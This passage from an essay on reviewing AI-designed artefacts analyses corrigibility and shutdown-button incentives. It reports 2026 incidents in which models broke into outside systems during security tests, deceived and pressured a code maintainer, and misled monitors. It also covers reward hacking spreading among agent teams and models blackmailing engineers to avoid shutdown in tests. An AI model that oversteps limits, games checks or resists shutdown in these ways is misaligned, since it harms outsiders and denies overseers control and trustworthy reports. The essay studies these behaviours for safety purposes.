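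A design system's reason to accept review depends on its own uncertainty as well as the reviewer's skill. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly and the delay loses nothing, waiting for the person's decision is never worse for the robot than acting. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, it has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. Suppose the design system wrongly puts the chance of a bad design at 1% instead of 10%. It then expects a perfect review to gain only 0.5, when the review would really gain 5, so it releases the design without review if the delay would lose 1. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which reworks the game, similarly describes a robot as having less incentive to defer when it is too certain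 of what an irrational person wants.

Developers cannot fix this by making the system doubt everything, because a system with no idea which designs are good cannot propose useful ones. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, excess uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, and designing an airframe involves an enormous number of choices.

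The result assumes that the system wants what the people want and is unsure what that is. Suppose instead that its developers reward it with 10 points for every design the company releases, good or bad.

| Arrangement | Average value to the people | Average score for the system |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 4 | 10 |
| Reviewer who misses half the bad designs | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Perfect reviewer | 9 | 9 |

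The system's preferences are now the opposite of the people's. A better reviewer lowers its score, so it has a reason to avoid review even when review takes no time. Making it less certain which designs are bad would not help, because bad designs do not in themselves lower its score. It might learn a great deal about what people want and use that knowledge only to predict which designs they will reject.

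Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation: the person is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A design system that could learn more from a product in use might have reason to release it first and learn from the results. With an aircraft, that could mean learning from an accident.

### Why corrigibility is hard to specify

Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people inspect, correct or stop it. It matters most when the system has the wrong goal, as in the last column of the table. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that such a system would by default have an incentive to resist correction, because almost any change to its goal would be a loss when judged by its current goal.

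Rewarding a design system for accepting correction can still leave it with a reason to interfere with oversight. Suppose the developers give an airframe system a shutdown button and two scores, one for following its instructions and one for shutting down without resistance once someone presses the button. If the system expects to score 8 by continuing to work, a score of 5 for shutting down gives it a reason to keep the engineer away from the button. Raising that score to 10 gives it a reason to get the engineer to press the button, perhaps by proposing an unusable design such as an airframe with no wings.

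The developers can set the shutdown score to whatever the system would otherwise have expected, in this case 8. Soares and colleagues found a general way to do this, which makes the system indifferent to being stopped. But an indifferent system has no reason to keep the button working or to tell anyone if it breaks.

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says researchers were hoping for an AI that would not fight to keep its shutdown button unpressed, would preserve the button's code if it could edit it, and would make any AI it designed respect the button too. The last requirement is especially relevant to design systems, which may produce control software or set up other agents. A system that is indifferent to its button would have a reason to leave it out of the next system if including it had any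 drawback, much as a topology optimiser removes material that carries little load. The supplement also acknowledges that it is unrealistic to suppose anyone could specify goals such as "follow user instruction" exactly, but the button problem remains even if that is assumed to be possible.

Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes making corrigibility the system's only goal. According to the summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin, he thinks any grander preferences, even ones people agree with, would become distorted as the system improved itself. The summary also says that no AI company is working on this strategy. A design system of this kind would have no concern of its own for the safety of an airframe, so the quality of its work would depend heavily on the people correcting it.

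*Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that the problem does not arise in a well-organised service, because people can discard proposals and the plans already include steps for revision. This is persuasive for a system that finishes a drawing and stops, but less so for agents that work for months and can edit their own instructions. It is also unclear how much of the mathematics applies to language models, since developers shape them through examples and feedback rather than writing down a single score for them to maximise.

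### Companies in a hurry

A company can decide to stop reviewing designs without any influence from its design system. A manager with the same figures can calculate that review adds 2.5 if the reviewer misses half the bad designs, so a delay costing 3 makes it a loss. The decision gets worse if other people bear part of the harm. Suppose a bad design does 50 of damage but the company pays for only 20. Releasing everything is then worth 9 − 2 = 7 to the company, and perfect review is worth 9 before the cost of delay. The company will drop the review once the delay costs more than 2, although the review saves 5 when everyone's losses are counted.

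Some software teams have already stopped requiring human review of code. StrongDM's team dropped it, and OpenAI's made it optional. Commercial pressure on aircraft approval existed before AI design systems did, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the usual example.

Drexler expects competition to do less damage than this suggests. He grants that the need for speed will push people to hand over tactical decisions, such as missile guidance and financial trading. But he argues that strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, so people can take AI's suggestions and still make the choice themselves. Approving an airframe seems closer to a strategic decision. However, Drexler adds that a decision maker short of time could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make a quick "gut choice". An engineer who signed a stress report that way would be reviewing it in name only. Drexler also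 argues that human oversight need not slow down research on AI itself, because people can guide and monitor it from outside the main loop. He excludes applications with direct effects on the world from that argument, so it does not cover aircraft.

Commercial pressure can also produce the kind of system that Omohundro and Bostrom worry about. Suppose a company is choosing between two design systems, each of which gets 10 designs in every 100 wrong. Reviewers catch eight of the first system's bad designs but only two of the second's, because the second's faults are harder to see. If they approve all the good designs, the first system has an approval rate of 92% and the second 98%. A company that chooses by approval rate will buy the second, even though eight of its bad designs pass review, compared with two of the first's. This can happen even if neither system has an internal model of the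 reviewer.

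## What AI systems have done when a check stood in their way

In 2026, several AI models broke into real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. The testers' records of what the models did and wrote bear on the dispute about motives. Omohundro and Bostrom would expect a capable model to get past an obstacle whenever that helps it reach its goal, and perhaps to protect itself and gather resources too. Drexler would expect a model with a limited task to finish it and stop. People who worry mainly about commercial pressure would ask which safeguards the company gave up to make a better product. The incidents and the experiments that followed all concern software, so applying them to the design of brackets and airframes takes some inference.

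### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. Each began with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions did not list which systems belonged to the exercise. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

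Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new software, installed the package, and the model then entered one firm's live database. It also looked briefly for money to help with the task. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs because the company shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model went looking for its target after the test machine shut down on schedule, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

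Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Most of those transcripts gave a model no opportunity to attack anyone, so the result makes such incidents seem rarer than they are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in its security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting outsiders in nine of 43 runs.

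*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, by the AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), describes the worst of those runs. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and tried to deceive and pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Of these incidents, this one is the most like a design system evading review, because the obstacle was a person checking code. But the maintainer was a stranger whom the model's operators had not appointed to check its work.

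### What the models' reasoning showed

Anthropic first attributed its incidents mostly to operational failure, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was a simulation. It later decided it had accepted those statements too readily. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions.

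Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when that could do harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

When researchers paused the run and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, it admitted the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Whether or not the model intended it, its reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about half when it could not.

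Järviniemi and colleagues resumed their run in a simulation, after adding to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, although when asked directly it usually said that this would harm a real person and was out of scope. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. A company that asks a design system whether a shortcut would be acceptable therefore learns little about what the system will do under pressure.

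### Finishing a task and wanting independence

A model that bypasses a restriction to finish a task may act exactly like one that wants to be free of human control. The two should behave differently when offered a way to end the task. Anthropic tested this with the unreleased research model by adding an instruction that it could stop without penalty if the test environment had failed. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A model that wanted independence would have had little reason to stop while it could still reach the internet.

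Mythos 5 was harder to stop. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had since done three more turns of work. Telling it plainly that the system was real always stopped the original plan, though in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated alternative. This looks more like a tendency to continue a task already under way than a wish for freedom.

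The remedy for a break-in by an AI agent depends on why the agent did it, even if the reason makes no difference to the victim. If agents misbehave because they cannot finish a task, a company can give them an acceptable way to report that the task is impossible. That would not help with a system that wanted independence, which might accept every restriction until it no longer needed its operators.

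Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models ran commands on an outside server, reached data that required a token or a fee, got around limits on one of their own tools and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the break-ins.

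Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide through a police web form while inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Nobody had thought to include a rule against lying to the police, so this case has more in common with a requirement missing from a design specification than with an attempt to escape control.

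Figures from ordinary use are much lower. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. That could still be up to 100 cases per million responses, and a monitor that accepts a model's excuses will miss some. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception.

The incidents fairly strongly support part of Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, because the models treated outsiders' systems, and in one case a human reviewer, as means to an end, and Mythos 5 looked for money. The incidents offer almost no support for the further prediction that a system will protect itself or seek lasting power. Drexler can reply that these were not bounded services in his sense, since the instructions didn't limit where the models could search, and the research model's readiness to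 quit is moderately good evidence for his view. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on restricting what a system can do, at least for today's models.

Most of the evidence that models have motives beyond their task comes from scenarios that researchers invented. In July 2026 Anthropic described simulations in which models acted against a user's instructions to protect another model, shape an evaluation or steer a human coworker. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on another simulation, in which Claude defended a check by continuing to raise the alarm about a failed safety test after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. These cases show that a model can act on something other than its instructions, but they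 are weak evidence of how often this happens in real work.

### Learning to cheat on tests

Some of this behaviour may begin with reward hacking. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model was trying to get the answers to the test it was taking. When Anthropic simulated a simplified version of this attack, none of its eight production models carried it out. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more willing to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

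Milder forms occur in normal training. Anthropic's classifier flagged about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes for biased reasoning. The most common kind was the excuse that the tests would not check something, which appeared in 42% of the flagged episodes, or roughly 1% of all episodes.

Punishing the behaviour can make it harder to see. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that when developers rewarded a model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to cheat. Training had selected for faults that the monitor could not see, and a company that chooses a design system by its approval rate does the same with its reviewers. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment, also from 2025, in which a model trained on real coding tasks began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety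 tools without being trained to do either.

### How cheating spreads through a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of cheating among agents that work together. Vaid ran 17 experiments on six commercial models with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent, and registered each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

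The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test. It cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

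When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

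Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected", cheated too. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record). This difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

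Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network was told to cheat. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Copying explains only part of this, because in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to make 14% of agents cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

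Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 cheated after one warning, and two cheated after a second warning. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline figures mostly describe that model. The other OpenAI models Vaid tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, though some did so much less often. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may not do the same, since Vaid cites another study in which Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

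A team of design agents could face the same situation. Suppose the automatic strength check for a set of 400 brackets has up and down swapped. A correct bracket fails, and the only brackets that pass are strong in the wrong direction or needlessly heavy. A good design agent would report the faulty check. If one agent submits a bracket that is strong in the wrong direction and the system accepts it, Vaid's results suggest that many other agents will copy it. To prevent this, a warning would have to reach them before they learn that the bracket was accepted.

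The fault's spread could help an engineer who examines a random sample. A sample of 20 from the 400 brackets would probably miss a single bad one, but if the fault spreads to 30% of them, the chance that the sample contains no bad brackets is less than one in a thousand. The engineer must still notice the fault, and should not rely on the check that the AI systems have all learned to satisfy.

Vaid's study is strong evidence that agents with small, well-defined tasks will game a faulty check, even against explicit instructions, and so that a narrow task is not enough to keep a system honest. It is little evidence for Omohundro's self-protecting agents. The same model rarely cheated when the shared record held only honest work and nearly always cheated when it held a cheat that had been accepted, which is hard to explain by a fixed desire to escape review.

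### Training against misbehaviour

Some good evidence supports Drexler's view that developers can train such behaviour away. In 2025 Anthropic tested models on fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports the company's view that the models learned this mainly from internet text about evil, self-preserving AI. If so, the blackmail was largely imitation, which Drexler had listed as a possible source of self-preservation, and it supports Omohundro less than it first appeared to.

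*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the problem, partly by training a model to advise people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or undermining oversight. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses lowered the blackmail rate in one test from 22% to 15%, and that including the ethical reasoning behind those responses lowered it to 3%. Anthropic's announcement, as quoted in skybrian's *Teaching Claude why*, states that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had done so. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also substantially reduced this kind of misbehaviour by first training models on documents about how they are supposed to behave.

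But the models that broke into outside systems all came after Haiku 4.5. Good behaviour in a short ethical dilemma evidently did not carry over to a hacking exercise that lasted 10 hours or more. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models at the company, judged in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly.

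Newer models do better on tests that resemble the incidents. In simulated coding tasks unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its permitted environment in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Part of the improvement may come from models noticing that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Opus 5.5, which is newer still, does this. The training results therefore support Drexler moderately well for situations developers thought to train for, and only weakly for others.

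Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 is the best evidence for concerns about commercial pressure. The company made two versions and trained only one of them on tasks that were impossible to complete properly, rewarding it for accepting failure. The other version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out that training a mistake and believes it probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. A later experiment supports this view. A version trained on a wider range of such tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased. This is one decision by one company, and the test results available at the time gave little warning of what the model would do.

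## Whether a design can be shown safe without being understood

People who would judge AI-made designs by tests alone can respond to Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 by making their tests more like real use. This is not enough for the most dangerous artefacts, because even a perfectly realistic test would take too long.

### How long a test would have to run

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the safety target for airliner systems such as flight controls. Under its *AC 25.1309-1B*, each failure that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft, must have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure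 in 30 years, and an aircraft has many systems that could fail this way.

Imagine engineers testing a flight-control program that fails at a constant but unknown rate. The chance that it runs for a given time without failing is

chance of no failure = e^(−failure rate × test time)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below some limit, the engineers need a test so long that a program failing at exactly that limit would get through it only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 makes the failure rate multiplied by the test time equal to the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. So

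failure-free test time ≈ 3 ÷ failure rate

Testing a program for a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand computers testing it in parallel would need 340 years. If the program fails and is repaired, the test has to start again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. If a design system delivered a new version every day, no test could run for long.

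In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered predicting a program's reliability by recording how much it improves with each repair and extending the curve. In an experiment they cite, a program's chance of failing on any one input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would take 23 repairs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. But the last of those bugs would appear so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years.

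Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing has diminishing returns because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In data from one command-and-control system, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. They also calculate that someone who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing.

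Some software doesn't have this problem. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and engineers can test it ten times a second, they could show the same reliability in only about 16 months. Aircraft controls, however, process ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that rate would be no faster than running them in normal use. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

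Computers have also become much faster, and in their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation now allows far more testing than they had expected. Confidence then depends on whether the simulator is right and whether the software that marks each answer correct or incorrect can be trusted, because even a billion simulated hours will not reveal that the simulator has up and down swapped.

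### What engineers rely on instead

For parts that wear out, engineers rely mainly on backups. The FAA tells them to assume that any single part will fail and to make sure that the failure cannot cause a catastrophe. If each of two hydraulic pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Showing that one pump fails no more than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing, or about four months with 100 pumps on test rigs.

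Backups do not protect against a mistake in the design, because two copies of a program contain the same mistake. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs share mistakes too. For simple systems, the FAA accepts exhaustive tests and direct inspection. For complex ones, it acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible and accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous where a failure would do more harm.

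The case for an airliner's software therefore rests much more on evidence about how people made and checked it than on any measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that regulators demanded a very low failure rate and, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted a method that did not demonstrate it. Airliners have nevertheless become very safe, so the method probably improves safety more than anyone can prove.

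It is difficult to say how much of that success would carry over to a design system, because development assurance assumes people who know why each requirement is there. A good track record helps only slowly. If nobody has any other evidence about a method of making designs, and all its designs so far have been sound, Littlewood and Strigini estimate

chance that the next design is sound = (designs so far + 1) ÷ (designs so far + 2)

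Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next design will be sound from the record of earlier ones. After ten sound designs in a row, the estimate is 11 ÷ 12, or about 92%. Reaching 99.9% takes nearly 1,000 in a row, and even then the estimate holds only if the next design resembles the earlier ones. Regulators have not let human programmers put flight-control programs into service on test results alone, so anyone who wants to do this with an AI-made program is asking for a looser standard.

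### Searching until something passes

Design systems can also make passing a test weaker evidence that a design is good, because they can try so many candidates. Suppose a system produces 1,000 brackets, of which only 10 are good, and the test passes every good bracket and 2% of the bad ones. About 20 of the 990 bad brackets pass along with the 10 good ones, so about two thirds of the brackets that pass are bad. If the system produces 10,000 brackets and still only 10 are good, about 95% of those that pass are bad.

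The same test works very well on designs from a careful engineering office. If 900 of the office's 1,000 brackets are good, the test passes those and two bad ones, so only about 0.2% of the passing designs are bad. Identical brackets break at the same load whatever their origin, but a reviewer with a test certificate doesn't know whether a particular bracket is good or bad. Its origin is evidence about how many bad designs were tested, which weakens the argument that origin cannot matter.

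A search guided by the test does worse than these figures suggest. An evolutionary program builds on the candidates that score well, so once it finds a weakness in the test, it will produce more designs that exploit that weakness. The 2% figure then no longer applies, because it was for bad designs that had not been selected for passing the test.

The remedy is a further test that the search has never used and that fails in different ways. If this test also wrongly passes 2% of bad brackets, independently of the first, about 0.4 of the 20 bad brackets remain with the 10 good ones, and the bad share falls from two thirds to about 4%. Repeating the original test would not remove any bad brackets, because all 20 have already passed it. The outside review of The AI Engineer's floating foundation was a further test of this kind.

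### Generated car software that outscored the engineers

In *Generation and Verification*, an October 2026 study of automotive software, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues show how a check can favour machine-made designs for poor reasons. They took 822 functions (small units of a program) from the production code of AUMOVIO, a German car-parts supplier, and had AI models write new versions from the same interfaces, documentation and requirements. Automatic checkers then counted how often each version broke rules inspired by the car industry's coding standards.

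| Code | Coding violations, C | Architecture violations, C | Coding violations, C++ | Architecture violations, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' shipped code | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Best generated code | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 0.02 |

The figures are averages per function, and the best model differs between the two programming languages. In C, every model scored better than the engineers whose code was already running in cars.

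Zinovyeva and colleagues looked at the outputs and concluded that the checkers were rewarding a coding style. Many C functions receive the address of some data, and an empty address can crash the program. The models wrote a check for this almost everywhere. Engineers often left it out because they knew another part of the program had already made sure the address was valid. The checkers only search for patterns of text within a function, so they counted the missing check as a violation. Repeating the check everywhere uses memory and makes the program's timing harder to analyse, which matters in a small computer that has to respond on time.

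The engineers had the fewest coding violations under the C++ rules, which put more weight on the company's own conventions. The models had also received the rules in their prompts, with examples of code that would pass and code that would fail. They were therefore writing code to pass the check, though nobody had trained them to deceive the checker.

Zinovyeva and colleagues did not compile the generated code, run it or test whether it met its requirements, so the study doesn't show that the code was worse. The models were also well behind the best available in October 2026. The study does show that code can score much better on a safety-related measure without being known to be safer. Nine AUMOVIO developers who tried the assistant for two weeks seem to have sensed this. Only one said its code always conformed to the rules, five said it did most of the time, and the other three were less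 favourable.

### A circuit that worked on one chip

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a more extreme case. In 1996, at the University of Sussex, Thompson used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit was built on a chip with thousands of small logic cells, whose functions and connections can be changed by loading new settings. The program could use a ten-by-ten block of these cells.

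Thompson's program loaded each candidate onto the real chip instead of simulating it, played it bursts of both tones and measured the average output voltage. A candidate scored well if the voltage differed greatly between the two tones. After several thousand generations, the output was steadily high for one tone and low for the other.

An engineer would normally solve this problem by counting a clock's ticks during each cycle of the tone. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the evolved circuit had no clock and used no outside components. How it worked without them is hard to explain, since the cells react in billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second to complete a cycle.

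Thompson held individual cells at a constant value to find out which ones mattered. Most made no difference, but a few affected performance even though no wired path connected them to the rest of the working circuit. They presumably acted through the power supply or through electrical effects between neighbouring cells, which logic designers normally try to suppress. The circuit worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the chip or to another chip of the same model.

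The circuit had passed its test by relying on quirks of one piece of silicon. A manufacturer making 10,000 copies would have had to test every one, perhaps again at higher temperatures. NASA's evolved antenna looked just as strange, but its performance depended on the shape of a wire, which a workshop can reproduce.

Testing the circuit on a second chip would have exposed the problem at once, without any theory of how the circuit worked. Thompson later evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures, and the resulting circuits tolerated the differences. But somebody first had to realise that the particular chip might matter, and testers may not think to check for a less famous quirk.

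### The Hartford roof and the Sleipner platform

People can also fail to understand designs they made themselves with a computer's help. Early on 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center, an arena in Connecticut, collapsed under snow and ice. About 5,000 people had watched basketball there a few hours earlier.

The roof was a lattice of steel bars, about 110 metres by 90, and its designers had relied on computer analysis to make it economical. Snow on such a roof squeezes the bars in its top layer. A slender bar under compression can suddenly bow sideways, and the load at which this happens depends strongly on the distance between its braces:

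buckling load ∝ 1 ÷ (distance between braces)²

The analysis treated the top bars, about nine metres long, as braced at their midpoints. But the bars along the edges had no effective brace there, so their unsupported length was twice what the designers had assumed and their buckling load about a quarter of the assumed value. Investigators hired by the city concluded that this had started the collapse. On their account, the computer analysis was correct, but for a roof with bracing that the real one lacked. Others put more blame on twisting of the bars or on a faulty weld.

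The builders had a warning when the roof, once in place, sagged about twice as far as the analysis predicted. The engineers replied that some difference between theory and reality was to be expected. The roof then stood for five winters, which must have looked like further evidence that they were right. The measurement had contradicted the model, but it could not help because the people responsible saw no reason to investigate the discrepancy.

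Sleipner A was to be a gas platform in the North Sea, standing on a hollow concrete base of 24 cells. On 23 August 1991, engineers were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare for attaching the deck when a wall cracked and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank and broke up on the seabed. Nobody died, but the total loss was about $700 million.

The wall stood where three cells met around a small triangular space open to the sea. Water pressed on the wall from that side, creating shear forces at its ends. The designers had used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into many small blocks and calculates the forces in each. Near these joints the blocks were too large and badly shaped, so the program underestimated the shear forces by about 47%, and the steel reinforcement the designers specified was inadequate.

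A rough calculation would have raised the alarm. The wall behaves much like a beam under an even load, so

shear force at each end ≈ water pressure × span ÷ 2

for each metre of the wall's height. After the accident, a more careful analysis predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, and it had actually failed at about 65. The engineers designed most of the replacement by hand, with methods from the 1970s, because they could not afford to wait for new computer results.

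Neither case shows that AI would do worse than people, since people chose both models. But a design system that optimises against a solver could make the Sleipner error more dangerous. If engineers use extra steel everywhere, the structure may happen to survive a solver's mistake. An optimiser removes steel wherever the solver calculates spare strength, including where the solver is wrong. The simple beam formula is useful because it doesn't contain the solver's mistake, and a person can work through it without understanding the rest of the platform.

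### Simple parts and wide margins

People use most machines without fully understanding them. Supporters of testing can also point out that a simple part with known physics doesn't need 340,000 years of testing on a rig. Suppose tests show that a type of bracket breaks at 20 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of scatter) of 1. The bracket has to carry 15 kilonewtons, which is five standard deviations below the average. If the strengths follow a bell curve, about one bracket in 3.5 million is too weak. Engineers can estimate the average and the scatter by breaking a few dozen brackets. If they could only count failures at 15 kilonewtons, they would need to test about 10 million brackets to show the same failure rate.

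Knowing the physics reduces the amount of testing needed. More load means more stress, so a bracket that holds at 15 kilonewtons in one direction will also hold at smaller loads in that direction. A margin is much less useful in software, because a program that works at one value may fail at another. A program that stores altitude in a 16-bit number can work at every height up to 32,767 feet and fail at 32,768. Littlewood and Strigini observe that programs usually fail because of particular combinations of events, and that engineers often cannot say what extra stress would mean for a program.

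Physical parts can also fail suddenly, as at Hartford, where the bars could buckle with little warning. Margins therefore help only against kinds of failure that somebody has identified. A plain bracket can fail in only a few ways, and engineers have long experience of them all. The bone-like bracket with forty struts can fail in more ways, including buckling of individual struts and cracks where they meet. I would accept the plain bracket on tests and a short calculation, but would want the bone-like bracket to survive the loss of a few struts as well as passing the same checks.

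### Limiting what the artefact can do

Instead of understanding a complicated program, engineers can sometimes rely on a run-time limit, a simple, separate device that monitors the program as it runs and takes over if it approaches a dangerous state.

In a self-driving car, an AI-made program of a million lines might decide how fast to drive. A small monitor measures the speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and applies the brakes fully when that distance falls to

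trigger distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × assumed deceleration)

The engineers choose cautious values, assuming that the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car at 6 metres per second squared, although good brakes can manage 8. At 20 metres per second, the car would travel 10 metres before the brakes respond and another 33 while braking, so the monitor triggers the brakes 43 metres from an obstacle. With good brakes, the car stops after 35 metres, 8 metres short of the obstacle. Whatever faults the large program has, it cannot drive the car into the obstacle while the monitor, the sensor and the brakes all work. The monitor's rule is short enough for engineers to read in full and prove formally.

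The arrangement also makes testing practical. If the program creates a dangerous situation at most once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor fails in at most one such situation in 10,000, an accident happens at most about once in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing the whole system would take 300 million hours. Testing the program and the monitor separately takes about 30,000 hours of driving and 30,000 staged emergencies, all without a failure. According to Littlewood and Strigini, Britain's nuclear regulator treated one in 10,000 as the lowest chance of failure that anyone could assume for safety-critical software, and separate protection systems made that acceptable.

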